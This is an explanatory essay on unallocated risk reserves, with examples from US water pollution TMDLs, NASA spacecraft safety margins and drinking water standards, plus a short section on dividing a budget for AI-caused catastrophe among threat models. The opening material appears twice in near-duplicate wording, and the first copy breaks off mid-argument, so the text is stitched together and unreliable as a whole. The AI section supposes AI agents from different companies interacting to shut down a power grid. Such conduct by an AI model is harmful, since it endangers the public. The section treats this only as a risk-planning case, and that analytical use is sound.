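# Reserves for unknown hazards when a total risk target is divided

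## What an unallocated reserve is and how to compare one with another

An unallocated reserve is the part of a total limit on risk or pollution that nobody assigns to a particular source. Regulators and engineers often start with a total risk target, which is the highest risk or pollutant load they accept from all sources together. Examples are the amount of a pollutant a lake may receive in a year and the acceptable probability that a spacecraft loses its crew. To enforce the target, they give each source or hazard on their list an allocation, a share of the target that it must stay within. If the allocations use up the whole target, the arrangement works only if the list is complete, so some schemes hold part of the target back for sources or hazards missing from the list.

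The bookkeeping rule behind every such scheme is the budget identity:

allocations + unallocated reserve ≤ total risk target

Suppose a lake can safely receive 100 units of a pollutant a year. The regulator allows a factory 30 units, a sewage works 25 and the surrounding farmland 20, and holds back the remaining 25 as a reserve. The reserve fraction, r, is the reserve divided by the total target, here 25%. The same calculation works for small accident probabilities, because adding the probabilities of separate rare accidents gives very nearly the probability that at least one happens, and any error is an overestimate.

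The regulator keeps the 25 units in one pool instead of padding each share because a surprise usually affects only one source. A shared pool can therefore be smaller than the sum of separate ones. In spacecraft engineering, Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) likewise place the margin for "unknown unknowns" at the level of the whole mission, expressly to keep the pool small, and give the subsystems no extra margin for that purpose.

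### Four ways to overshoot the listed sum

Suppose the lake has a bad year, and four different things go wrong.

Heavy rain washes 24 units off the fields, compared with a long-run average of 20. The average was right, and the extra 4 units are natural variation that no amount of study would have prevented.

The flow meter at the sewage works reads low. The regulator's table lists a discharge of 25 units, but the true discharge is 28. This is an error in an estimated value, and a better meter would reduce it.

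Everyone knew that the factory's storage pond leaked, and the regulator counted the leak as 1 of the factory's 30 units. But the lining has cracked in a way nobody had considered, so the leak is really 9 units and the factory's total is 38. The pond is an underappreciated hazard, meaning a hazard on the list whose probability or severity people have badly underestimated.

Finally, a forgotten landfill drains 12 units into the lake. The landfill is an unknown hazard because it can cause the harm but is on nobody's list when the regulator divides the total.

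The lake receives 102 units. The listed sum was 75, so the overshoot is 27 units, of which the landfill accounts for 12.

The difference between ordinary error and an underappreciated hazard is unclear, and NASA's safety analysts have tried to define it. The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) defines an underappreciated risk as a scenario that analysts have correctly identified but whose likelihood or severity they underestimate, and an unknown risk as one they have not identified. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) adds that the underestimate must come from a gap in knowledge about how the risk arises, so a figure that is low only because nobody has yet done the detailed analysis does not count.

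By this test, both Space Shuttle disasters came from underappreciated hazards. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), point out that engineers knew before the *Challenger* accident that the O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before the *Columbia* accident that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. In both cases the engineers misjudged the size of the danger, largely because earlier flights had gone well. Chernobyl is closer to the landfill case, because the operator errors that caused it were outside the scope of the risk analyses of the time.

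Strictly, a reserve for unknown hazards is only for unforeseen hazards like the landfill. Analysts can use data to work out separate allowances for variation and estimation error. Goddard's rules keep these allowances apart. They require missions to carry enough propellant for a three-sigma case, a statistically extreme combination of poor launch, engine and navigation performance. The engineer responsible for each item also adds an allowance for the mass it will probably gain as the design matures. The mission-level margin for unknown unknowns is added to that expected growth.

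Underappreciated hazards are harder to keep out of the reserve, because nobody can tell which hazards on the list have been badly underestimated until something goes wrong. NASA's margin for safety risk covers both unknown and underappreciated hazards. That is sensible for NASA, but its figures overstate the reserve needed for unknown hazards alone.

Sharing one reserve also has a drawback. If rain and the faulty meter first use 7 units of the lake's reserve, 18 are left for the pond and the landfill, which together need 20.

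### Explicit and implicit margins

The regulator's 25 units are an explicit margin, a stated quantity subtracted from the total before anyone divides the rest. NASA's safety performance margin has the same form. The agency starts with the highest tolerable probability of loss from all causes, subtracts an amount for unknown and underappreciated risks, and requires designers to stay within what remains.

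An implicit margin is protection that comes from cautious assumptions, with no stated quantity subtracted. The regulator could assign all 100 units and still leave the lake some margin by calculating each share as if the factory ran at full capacity every day and it rained constantly. Actual discharges in an ordinary year would be lower, but nobody knows how much lower until someone repeats the calculation with best estimates. If those total 80 units, the cautious assumptions provided the equivalent of a 20% reserve fraction.

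Implicit margins avoid an argument about how large the unknown risk is, and nobody can lobby for a share of a reserve that isn't listed in any table. But their size depends on how cautious the analysts were about known sources of risk, which has no particular connection with the sources missing from the list. They can also disappear by accident, because an analyst who replaces a pessimistic assumption with a measured value improves the estimate but unintentionally removes part of the margin.

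Some calculations contain very little of this hidden slack. Dezfuli and colleagues report that, for crewed flights to the International Space Station, NASA compares the *mean* estimated probability of losing the crew with its limits. Analysts typically use deliberately high bounding figures only for minor contributors whose combined effect is small. Such a calculation has almost no margin for unknown hazards unless one is added explicitly.

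### A common scale

Reserves are expressed in tonnes, dollars, probabilities or percentages of different quantities, so comparing them requires a common scale. One such scale is the underestimation factor, K, which is the true total risk divided by the risk estimated from listed hazards. In the lake's bad year, K was 102/75, or 1.36.

The link between K and the reserve fraction takes three steps. Call the total target T, and suppose the listed hazards are estimated to fill their allocations exactly. The estimate is then (1 − r) × T. The true total is K times as large, K × (1 − r) × T. For this to stay within T, K can be at most 1/(1 − r). Turned round, the reserve fraction that just covers a given K is

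r = 1 − 1/K

| Reserve fraction r | Largest K it covers | Reserve as a share of the listed estimate (K − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 67% | 3 | 200% |
| 80% | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

The underestimate a reserve can cover grows faster than the reserve itself. A reserve of 10%, a common figure in US water pollution limits, covers an underestimate of up to 1.11 times. A reserve of 25% covers up to 1.33 times, which is why the lake overshot by 2 units. Covering a fivefold underestimate, roughly what Benjamin and colleagues consider typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience, takes a reserve of 80%. NASA uses that factor in an example in its handbook. If the highest tolerable probability of loss is 0.01 and the true risk is five times the known risk, the known risk may be at most 0.01/5, or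 0.002, which leaves a reserve of 0.008.

Percentages from different fields can mislead if their denominators differ. Benjamin and colleagues divide the margin by the known risk, so their "margin ratio" is K − 1, and a margin ratio of 4 equals a reserve fraction of 80%. The denominator can differ even within one table of engineering rules. Goddard Space Flight Center calculates power margin as a share of the power available, which matches r, but it calculates mass margin as a share of the current estimated mass, before the allowance for expected growth. For a spacecraft with an estimated mass of 100 kg and a growth allowance of 20 kg, a 15% mass margin means a limit of 135 kg, and the 15 kg held back is 11% of that limit.

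K assumes a serious attempt to list every source, and Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying their factors to an analysis that knowingly leaves out important ones. K can also change when safety improves. A ratio is still useful because safety measures often work broadly, so known and unknown risks tend to fall together and their ratio stays roughly steady. After the *Columbia* accident, for example, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to find damage from foam, and the same pictures would reveal damage from micrometeoroids. A narrow measure, however, can change the ratio. Suppose the lake receives 75 units from listed sources and 25 from unlisted ones, so that K is 1.33, and a new filter at the factory removes 25 of the listed units. The lake is cleaner, but K has risen to 75/50, or 1.5. If a regulator then tightened the target to 75 units and kept the old 25% reserve,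 the reserve would be less than 19 units, while unlisted sources would still contribute 25.

### Why budgets for money and mass have reserves and risk targets mostly do not

Engineers would consider it reckless to commit to a cost or a launch mass without a reserve. NASA's handbook describes a procedure in which analysts build probability distributions for the main drivers of cost and schedule, then recommend enough reserve for 70% confidence in both. Benjamin and colleagues noticed that safety policies for spacecraft, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons did not require any margin between the calculated probability and the limit. These policies did encourage probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates total risk by listing accident scenarios and adding their probabilities. In their view, leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that unknown and underappreciated risks are small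 compared with the known ones.

That assumption looks weak because PRA is good at tracing how component failures combine through the connections the designers intended, but usually misses interactions that have little to do with those connections. Tests of single subsystems tend to miss these interactions too, and full tests in flight conditions are too expensive to run often enough to demonstrate a low probability.

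In its report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked for a "healthy margin" between calculated risk and the safety threshold for the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule. According to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, the panel reasoned that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) describes the design at maturity, so the actual risk of early flights could be significantly higher. NASA's handbook had by then begun to call for such a reserve, but Dezfuli and colleagues acknowledged that the agency's safety thresholds did not explicitly address the problem.

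I suspect the gap persisted because of what people can see.

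## What an unallocated reserve is and how to compare one with another

An unallocated reserve is the part of a total limit on risk or pollution that nobody assigns to a particular source. Regulators and engineers often start with a total risk target, which is the highest risk or pollutant load they accept from all sources together. It might limit the amount of a pollutant a lake receives in a year, or the probability that a spacecraft loses its crew. To enforce the target, they give each source or hazard on their list an allocation, a share of the target that it must stay within. If the allocations use up the whole target, a source missing from the list can push the total over it, so some schemes hold part of the target back for missing sources.

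The bookkeeping rule behind every such scheme is the budget identity:

allocations + unallocated reserve ≤ total risk target

If a lake can safely receive 100 units of a pollutant a year, a regulator might allow a factory 30 units, a sewage works 25 and the surrounding farmland 20, and hold the remaining 25 in reserve. The reserve fraction, r, is the reserve divided by the total target, here 25%. The same calculation works for small accident probabilities, because adding the probabilities of separate rare accidents gives very nearly the probability that at least one of them happens, and any error is an overestimate.

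The regulator keeps the 25 units in one pool instead of padding each share because a surprise usually hits only one source, so a shared pool can be smaller than the sum of separate ones. Spacecraft engineers use the same reasoning. Under Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), projects keep the pool small by holding the margin for "unknown unknowns" at the level of the whole mission, and subsystems get no extra margin of their own for that purpose.

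### Four ways to overshoot the listed sum

Suppose the lake has a bad year, and four different things go wrong.

Heavy rain washes 24 units off the fields, compared with a long-run average of 20. This is natural variation, since the average was right and more study would not have reduced the variation.

The flow meter at the sewage works reads low, so the regulator's table lists a discharge of 25 units when the true figure is 28. This is an error in an estimated value, and a better meter would reduce it.

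Everyone knew the factory's storage pond leaked, and the regulator counted the leak as 1 of the factory's 30 units. But the lining has cracked in a way nobody had considered, so the leak is really 9 units and the factory's total is 38. The pond is an underappreciated hazard, which is a hazard that is on the list but whose probability or severity people have badly underestimated.

Finally, a forgotten landfill drains 12 units into the lake. The landfill is an unknown hazard, which means a source of the harm that is not on anyone's list when the regulator divides the total.

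The lake receives 102 units. The listed sum was 75, so the overshoot is 27 units, of which the landfill accounts for 12.

Ordinary error is hard to distinguish from an underappreciated hazard, and NASA's safety analysts have tried to clarify the difference. The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) defines an underappreciated risk as a scenario that analysts have correctly identified but whose likelihood or severity they underestimate, and an unknown risk as one they have not identified. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, add that the underestimate must come from a gap in knowledge about how the risk arises, so an estimate that is low only because nobody has yet done the detailed analysis does not count.

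By this test, both Space Shuttle disasters came from underappreciated hazards. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out that engineers knew before the *Challenger* accident that the O-rings, seals in the booster rockets, could fail in the cold. They also knew before the *Columbia* accident that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. In both cases they underestimated the danger, largely because earlier flights had gone well. Chernobyl is more like the landfill, because the operator errors that caused it were outside the scope of the risk analyses of the time.

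Strictly speaking, a reserve for unknown hazards is only for the landfill. Variation and estimation error show up in data, so analysts can calculate an allowance for each. Goddard's rules keep these allowances separate. Missions carry enough propellant for a three-sigma case, a statistically extreme run of poor launch, engine and navigation performance. The engineer responsible for each item adds an allowance for the mass it will probably gain as the design matures. The mission-level margin for unknown unknowns is in addition to that expected growth.

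Underappreciated hazards are harder to keep out of the reserve, because nobody can tell which hazards on the list have been badly underestimated until something goes wrong. NASA's margin for safety risk sensibly covers unknown and underappreciated hazards together, so its figures overstate the reserve needed for unknown hazards alone.

Letting everything draw on one reserve also has a drawback. If the rain and the faulty meter use 7 units of the lake's reserve first, 18 are left for the pond and the landfill, which together need 20.

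### Explicit and implicit margins

The regulator's 25 units are an explicit margin, a stated amount subtracted from the total before the rest is divided. NASA's safety performance margin has the same form. The agency starts with the highest tolerable probability of loss from all causes, subtracts an amount for unknown and underappreciated risks, and holds the designers to what remains.

An implicit margin is protection that comes from cautious assumptions, without any stated subtraction. The regulator could assign all 100 units and still leave the lake some margin by calculating each share as if the factory ran at full capacity every day and the rain never stopped. Real discharges would be lower in an ordinary year, but nobody would know how much lower until someone repeated the calculation with best estimates. If those estimates totaled 80 units, the cautious assumptions would equal a reserve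 fraction of 20%.

Implicit margins avoid an argument about how large the unknown risk is, and nobody can lobby for a share of a reserve that appears in no table. But their size depends on how cautious the analysts were about the sources they already knew, which has no particular connection with what is missing from the list. They can also disappear by accident, because an analyst who replaces a pessimistic assumption with a measured value improves the estimate but unintentionally removes part of the protection.

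Some calculations contain very little of this hidden slack. Dezfuli and colleagues report that NASA measures the risk of crewed flights to the International Space Station by the *mean* estimated probability of losing the crew. Analysts typically use deliberately high bounding figures only for minor contributors whose combined effect is small. Such a measure includes hardly any margin for the unknown unless one is added explicitly.

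### A common scale

Reserves are stated in tonnes, dollars, probabilities and percentages of different quantities, so comparing them requires a common scale. The underestimation factor, K, is the true total risk divided by the risk analysts estimate from listed hazards. In the lake's bad year, K was 102/75, or 1.36.

The link between K and the reserve fraction is short to derive. Call the total target T, and suppose the estimates for the listed hazards exactly fill their allocations. The estimated total is then (1 − r) × T. The true total is K times as large, K × (1 − r) × T. For this to stay within T, K can be at most 1/(1 − r). Turned round, the reserve fraction that just covers a given K is

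r = 1 − 1/K

| Reserve fraction r | Largest K it covers | Reserve as a share of the listed estimate (K − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 67% | 3 | 200% |
| 80% | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

The underestimate a reserve can cover is not proportional to the reserve's size. A reserve of 10%, a common figure in US water pollution limits, covers an underestimate by a factor of up to 1.11. A reserve of 25% covers a factor of up to 1.33, which is why the lake overshot by 2 units. Covering a fivefold underestimate, roughly what Benjamin and colleagues consider typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience, requires a reserve of 80% of the target. NASA's handbook gives an example with that factor. If the highest tolerable probability of loss is 0.01 and the true risk is five times the known risk, the known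 risk may be at most 0.01/5, or 0.002, and the remaining 0.008 is the reserve.

Percentages from different fields can mislead if they have different denominators. Benjamin and colleagues divide the margin by the known risk, so their "margin ratio" is K − 1, and a margin ratio of 4 equals a reserve fraction of 80%. The denominator can change even within one table of engineering rules. Goddard Space Flight Center calculates power margin as a share of the power available, which matches r, so a 15% power margin is a reserve fraction of 15%. It calculates mass margin as a share of the current estimated mass, before the allowance for expected growth. For a spacecraft with an estimated mass of 100 kg and a growth allowance of 20 kg, a 15% mass margin means a limit of 135 kg, and the 15 kg margin is 11% of that limit.

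K assumes that analysts have seriously tried to list every hazard, and Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying their factors to an analysis that knowingly leaves out important sources. K also changes when people fix problems. The argument for using a ratio is that safety measures often protect against many hazards, including unknown ones. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to find damage from foam, and the same pictures could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Such broad measures tend to reduce known and unknown risks together, so their ratio stays roughly steady.

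A narrow measure breaks the pattern. Suppose the lake receives 75 units from listed sources and 25 from unlisted ones, so K is 1.33. A new filter at the factory then removes 25 units. The lake is cleaner, but K rises to 75/50, or 1.5. If a regulator then tightened the target to 75 units and kept the old 25% reserve, the reserve would be less than 19 units, while unlisted sources would still contribute 25.

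### Why budgets for money and mass have reserves and risk targets mostly do not

Engineers would think it reckless to commit to a cost or a launch mass without a reserve. NASA's handbook describes a procedure in which analysts build probability distributions for the main drivers of cost and schedule, then recommend enough reserve for 70% confidence in both. Benjamin and colleagues observed that safety policy for spacecraft, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons did not require any such margin between the calculated probability of an accident and the limit. Policymakers only encouraged probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts estimate total risk by listing accident scenarios and adding their probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues argued that leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with the known ones.

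That assumption looks weak. PRA is good at tracing how component failures combine through the connections the designers intended, but it usually misses interactions that have little to do with those connections. Tests of single subsystems tend to miss them too, and full tests in flight conditions cost too much to run often enough to demonstrate a low probability.

In its report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked for a "healthy margin" between calculated risk and the safety threshold for the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule. According to FYI, AIP's science policy news service, the panel reasoned that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) describes the design at maturity, so the actual risk of early flights could be significantly higher. NASA's handbook had already begun to call for such a reserve, but Dezfuli and colleagues acknowledged that the agency's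 safety thresholds did not explicitly address the problem.

Part of the explanation is probably that cost and mass are easier to observe than risk. A cost overrun shows up while the programme is still running, and somebody has to pay for it. Mass is even easier to observe than cost. Goddard's required mass margin falls from 15% at an early design review to zero in the last phase before launch, by which time engineers can weigh the hardware. But when a system has flown only a handful of times, analysts have to infer its loss probability from the same model whose completeness is in doubt. A safety margin shrinks only as operation reveals the hazards the model missed.

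Routinely holding a reserve does not ensure that it is large enough. Benjamin and colleagues cite US government auditors who found that the expected cost of the James Webb Space Telescope grew by a factor of 3.6 between 1996 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Covering that growth would have taken a reserve of 72% on the common scale. They also cite a Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysis of 34 NASA missions, which found that estimates of cost reserves had not become more accurate in 20 years.

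Two reserves with the same r can also differ in how likely they are to be large enough. Cost reserves are meant to give 70% confidence and mass margins a higher level, while NASA treats its safety margin as a best estimate of the missing risk because it considers the uncertainty too great to justify a high-confidence figure. A reserve that matches a best estimate of K will sometimes be too small, even if the estimate was good.

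### The order of the decisions

Whoever sets a reserve must first decide what it is for. A growth reserve held for a second factory, for example, can't cover a forgotten landfill once the factory opens. The purpose also affects what form the reserve should take, since cautious assumptions about the farmland may protect well against wet years but poorly against sources nobody has listed. It makes sense to argue about size only after settling purpose and form, because the K that the reserve must cover depends on what the reserve has to absorb. The size will need adjusting as the system changes or experience builds up. Somebody also needs the authority to draw on the reserve when a new hazard turns up, and a rule for when the listed sources must give up some of their shares instead.

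Whether a number is warranted is easiest to judge at the end, once the range of plausible answers is known. If the evidence allows any K between 1.5 and 10, the reserve could be anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of the target, and a single published percentage would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

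## Deciding what the reserve is for: uncertainty, growth or unlisted sources

Pollution limits for US lakes and rivers can include one entry for uncertainty and another for growth, so they are a good place to see why the purpose of a reserve matters. Under the Clean Water Act, when a water body is too polluted to meet its quality standards, the state calculates a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet them. The state divides that total among the sources and sends the result to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for approval. With every possible term included, the division is:

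loading capacity = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety + reserve capacity

Loading capacity is the total target. Wasteload allocations go to point sources, such as factories and sewage works with discharge permits. Load allocations go to nonpoint sources, such as farmland, and to natural background. The margin of safety is for uncertainty. Reserve capacity is a growth reserve, a share held for future sources of a kind people already understand.

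The law requires a margin of safety but leaves reserve capacity to the states. In a draft memo, EPA (2012) defined loading capacity as the sum of the two kinds of allocation and the margin of safety, with no term for growth. States that add the term keep it separate from the margin of safety. The standard report outline in the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Reviewing total maximum daily load reports* (2020) has separate headings for the two. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources gives reserve capacity its own column in its phosphorus tables for the Door/Kewaunee region.

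In a TMDL for the lake in the previous section, the factory and the sewage works would have 55 units of wasteload allocation and the farmland 20 units of load allocation. The regulator would have to state how much of the remaining 25 is for growth. If 15 units are for growth, only 10 permanently protect the lake against mistakes.

Growth doesn't always need a reserve. Federal rules define both kinds of allocation to include future sources, so a state can put expected growth directly into them. Werbach (2010), in *Third Party TMDLs*, a set of slides from EPA's regional staff, advised that if a facility is going to expand, its allocation should use the expanded load from the start. When towns spread, Minnesota moves load from the nonpoint allocation to the permitted stormwater systems, which leaves the total unchanged. Neither method uses the margin of safety, which Werbach said "can't be used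 later" for growth because it is not a temporary allowance.

### Whether the margin covers unlisted sources

None of the four terms is specifically for a source that nobody has listed, but the margin of safety comes closest. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Margin of safety* (2017) quotes the legal definition, under which the margin accounts for "any lack of knowledge concerning the relationship between effluent limitations and water quality". A forgotten landfill arguably fits that wording, since it could make the lake fail its water quality standard even if every permit holder met its limit.

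In practice, regulators set the margin according to how well they understand the sources they have listed. Minnesota's guidance supports a smaller margin where analysts have checked their model against long records from many monitoring sites, and a larger one where data are poor. Monitoring data can also help with unlisted sources, because samples from the lake contain pollution from all sources, listed or not. If the landfill was already leaking when the state took its samples, the measured total includes its 12 units, although analysts may attribute them to the farmland. But if the landfill starts leaking later, the earlier samples can't account for it, however good the data are.

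A broad category can also hide the problem. Minnesota's analysts often calculate the load allocation as what remains after subtracting the margin and the wasteload allocations, and they may give all sources without permits a single combined figure. On paper, that figure includes the landfill. But if the farmland uses all of it, nothing is left for the landfill, and the table looks complete even though it doesn't protect the lake from sources it omits.

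### How people confuse growth with protection

The simplest way is to use one percentage for two purposes. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, a paper for water quality practitioners, presents this as an acceptable method, in which an explicit margin can also include reserve capacity for unknown population growth or for the effects of climate change on water quality.

There is a case for using one reserve to cover both uncertainty and growth. Nobody knows exactly how fast a town will grow, and some growth, such as new houses with septic tanks, may add pollution without a discharge permit. How a lake will respond to pollution is also uncertain, because climate change could alter it. A shared reserve can also be smaller than two separate ones.

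The reserve is much more likely to go to growth first. A company that wants to open a factory will ask for a permit and can say exactly how much capacity it needs, but nobody asks for capacity on behalf of a forgotten landfill. The factory also uses its share every year once it opens, whereas a reserve for surprises works only if most of it remains when a surprise happens.

Suppose a river's TMDL has a loading capacity of 100 units. The state allocates 90 and labels the other 10 "margin of safety and future growth". Over the next decade it grants three new permits, for 4, 3 and 3 units, and takes them all from the combined 10 units.

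| Stage | Allocated | Left over | Largest K covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 90 | 10 | 1.11 |
| After the first permit | 94 | 6 | 1.06 |
| After the second permit | 97 | 3 | 1.03 |
| After the third permit | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

If all the estimates are 5% too low, the river receives 94.5 units at first and stays within its limit. After the third permit, the same error produces 105 units, which exceeds the limit. The original TMDL still shows a 10% margin unless the state has revised the table. No single permit looks reckless, since each one fits within the remaining capacity.

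With separate reserves, the state would have allocated only 80 units at the start and held 10 for uncertainty and 10 for growth. The same three permits would have used up the growth reserve and left the uncertainty reserve intact. Existing dischargers would have had 10 fewer units from the first day, so they have a good reason to prefer a combined reserve.

People can also make the opposite mistake and cite a growth reserve as protection. An unused growth reserve protects the river only until the expected sources arrive. Implicit margins have a similar problem. Werbach told states to calculate a sewage works' allocation from its permitted design flow. A works running at 60% of that flow is well below its allocation, and an analyst might count the difference as a margin created by a cautious assumption. But the works is allowed to use that difference, and probably will as more homes connect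 to it.

A reserve's stated purpose can differ from its actual use. Minnesota describes reserve capacity as an allowance for future growth, but as of 2020 the state had used it only in lake phosphorus TMDLs, for existing populations without sewers. Presumably the state expected a sewage works to take over their waste, which would move an existing source from one category of the allocation to another.

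The Chesapeake Bay reserve had yet another purpose. In 2010 EPA was drafting a TMDL that would divide nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment among six states and the District of Columbia. On July 1 it announced a temporary reserve of 5% with the draft nitrogen and phosphorus allocations, according to a memo by EPA (2010). In an earlier letter, EPA (2010) had explained that the reserve was for any change in estimated loads from two planned updates to its computer model, one on how well farmers' nutrient management worked and the other on the characteristics of suburban land. The reserve was not meant as room for unlisted sources or new towns.

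So the 5% was an allowance for estimation error in known sources, which explains why it could be temporary. In the letter accompanying the draft allocations, EPA (2010) said it might revise or remove the reserve in 2011, when the states wrote the second round of their cleanup plans. Once an updated model shows whether farms were polluting more than the old one estimated, the regulator no longer needs an allowance for that difference, but no model update could show that the list of sources was complete. EPA's final *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010), issued that December, had an implicit margin of safety for nitrogen and phosphorus and an explicit one only for sediment.

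### Leaving room for sources a regulator doesn't control

Drinking water standards deal with a related problem. A person can take in the same chemical through water, food and air, but a water regulator controls only the water. If the regulator allowed water to supply the whole safe dose, anyone who also took in the chemical from food would exceed it.

EPA's answer is the relative source contribution, which is the share of the safe dose that the regulator assigns to water. The starting point is the reference dose, a daily intake per kilogram of body weight that EPA treats as safe. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment summarises the method in OEHHA's *Risk Assessment for Chemicals in Drinking Water*:

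goal for drinking water = reference dose × body weight × relative source contribution ÷ litres drunk per day

The share must be between 20% and 80%, and regulators use 20% when they lack adequate data. For a reference dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, a 70 kg adult can safely take in 0.7 milligrams a day. If that adult drinks 2 litres of water a day, the goal would be 0.35 milligrams per litre with nothing held in reserve. An 80% share lowers the goal to 0.28, and a 20% share lowers it to 0.07.

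Most of what the 20% default holds back is for exposure through food and air, which are known routes that regulators lack good measurements for. The 80% ceiling is closer to a reserve for unknown sources, because it applies even when the data seem to show that nearly all exposure comes from water.

OEHHA's summary also includes a formula that subtracts the measured exposure from other sources and allocates the rest of the safe dose to water. If food supplies 10% of the safe dose, water gets the other 90%, for a goal of 0.315 milligrams per litre, and nothing is left for a source nobody measured. With the 80% ceiling, water and food together supply 90%, leaving 10% for exposure that isn't in the data.

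The lower bound has the opposite effect. Under EPA's guidance, the allocation to water should not be unreasonably small, and total exposure should not exceed the reference dose. These principles can conflict. If food already supplied 90% of the safe dose, giving water its minimum 20% would bring the total to 110%. The minimum makes the standard more practical for water suppliers, but in such a case the allocations exceed the target even without counting any unknown sources.

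OEHHA also lists complaints about the method: the guidance on estimating the share is vague, exposure data are scarce or poor, and regulators tend to overuse the 20% default, which may be more protective than necessary. The last complaint is serious because someone has to pay for water treatment four times as strict as the ceiling would require. But the default also gives anyone who wants a looser standard a reason to collect the missing data. That incentive works for exposure through food, which researchers can measure, but not for a route nobody has thought of.

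Radiation protection regulators similarly set a dose constraint for a single source, such as one nuclear site, below the limit on a member of the public's total dose from all regulated sources. The gap leaves room for a second site nearby. It could also cover the dose from a source missing from the regulator's records, but only while other known sites are not using it.

### Growth and new mechanisms in a risk budget

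The same distinction applies when the total is a probability of harm from AI. Suppose a government sets a maximum acceptable yearly probability of a catastrophe caused with the help of AI and divides it among listed threat models. Each threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a severe harm, including the actor, the capability and the steps involved. One example is a criminal group using a model to attack a power grid.

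If a second developer releases a model that is equally useful for that attack, the added risk is growth. Analysts already understand the mechanism and can estimate the increase from what they know about the first model. The government can make room for it with a growth reserve or by requiring stronger safeguards from both developers. But if AI agents run by different companies shut down the grid by interacting in a way nobody had considered, that is an unknown hazard. A government that uses its reserve for unknown hazards to cover every new model will exhaust it in the same way as the river's regulator.

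Whether a hazard counts as unknown depends partly on how broadly analysts write the list. If an entry covers any criminal use of AI against infrastructure, a new method of attack belongs to a listed hazard, and the error may lie in its estimated probability. If the entry describes one method against one kind of power station, the same attack looks like an unknown hazard. A regulator could therefore seem to eliminate the unknown part of the budget by writing broader entries, much as a single load allocation can nominally cover a landfill. Harm should be attributed to a listed hazard only if the estimate behind the entry accounted for the mechanism that caused it.

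Growth can also create new ways to cause harm. Two factories might each discharge a chemical that is harmless alone, but the mixture might kill fish. Likewise, a thousand AI agents may fail in ways that one agent can't, so multiplying one agent's risk by a thousand could miss the most important part of the total risk. A growth reserve calculated by multiplication covers only more of the same harm, so the reserve for unknown hazards has to cover any harm that arises from interactions.

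### Finding out what a reserve is really for

Four questions help to identify the purpose of a reserve, whatever its label:

1. Can a new source apply for it? If a regulator can assign part of the reserve to a new factory, or to another AI model with a familiar hazard, that part is for growth.
2. What evidence determined its size? A population forecast points to growth, while sparse monitoring data or a planned model update points to estimation error. A reserve for unlisted sources would need evidence about what earlier lists had missed.
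3. What would allow the regulator to release it? EPA could reconsider the Chesapeake reserve once it had updated its model. No single study can settle whether a list of hazards is complete, so a reserve with a fixed end date is probably for something else.
4. How much remains when every expected source is operating at its full permitted level? Only this remainder can absorb errors and surprises in the long run. For the river with the combined 10%, it is zero.

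## Choosing a stated percentage or cautious assumptions: water pollution limits

After a state separates its allowance for uncertainty from its allowance for growth, it has to decide how large the uncertainty allowance should be and whether to state it as a number. The Clean Water Act requires a margin for "any lack of knowledge" but does not specify a size or a method.

Under EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-based Decisions* (1991), the margin normally comes from cautious assumptions in the calculations, and a state adds a separate term only if it needs more protection than those assumptions provide. EPA's later *Guidelines for Reviewing TMDLs under Existing Regulations issued in 1992* (2002) presents implicit and explicit margins simply as two options. A state has to describe the cautious assumptions behind an implicit margin or identify the load set aside for an explicit one.

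New York chose an explicit margin for phosphorus in the reservoirs that supply New York City. According to the National Academies (2000), analysts converted the target of 20 micrograms of phosphorus per litre into an annual load with the Vollenweider equation, which relates the phosphorus entering a lake to the concentration in its water. They then subtracted 10% as the margin. If the equation gave 1,000 kg a year, the sources would share 900 kg.

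The District of Columbia and Maryland chose an implicit margin in their 2007 TMDL for sediment in the Anacostia River, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed in *Anacostia Riverkeeper, Inc. v. Jackson* (2011). They relied on cautious modelling assumptions instead of subtracting a reserve from the total. They modelled the river as it was from 1995 to 1997, when conditions were worse. They left out the aging of sediment and the trapping of particles by underwater plants, both of which would have made the predicted water clearer. They also assumed that sewage works and factories discharged at their maximum rates, not their average ones. Each assumption made the modelled river dirtier than the real one, so the TMDL required larger cuts.

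### The customary 10%

The best evidence on what states do comes from *Margin of Safety in TMDLs* (Nunoo and colleagues, 2020). Nunoo and colleagues used natural language processing to extract the margins and the stated reasons for them from a sample of TMDLs approved between 2002 and 2016. The most common margin was 10% of the estimated loading capacity. TMDL developers set 84% of the explicit margins without using any method to estimate uncertainty.

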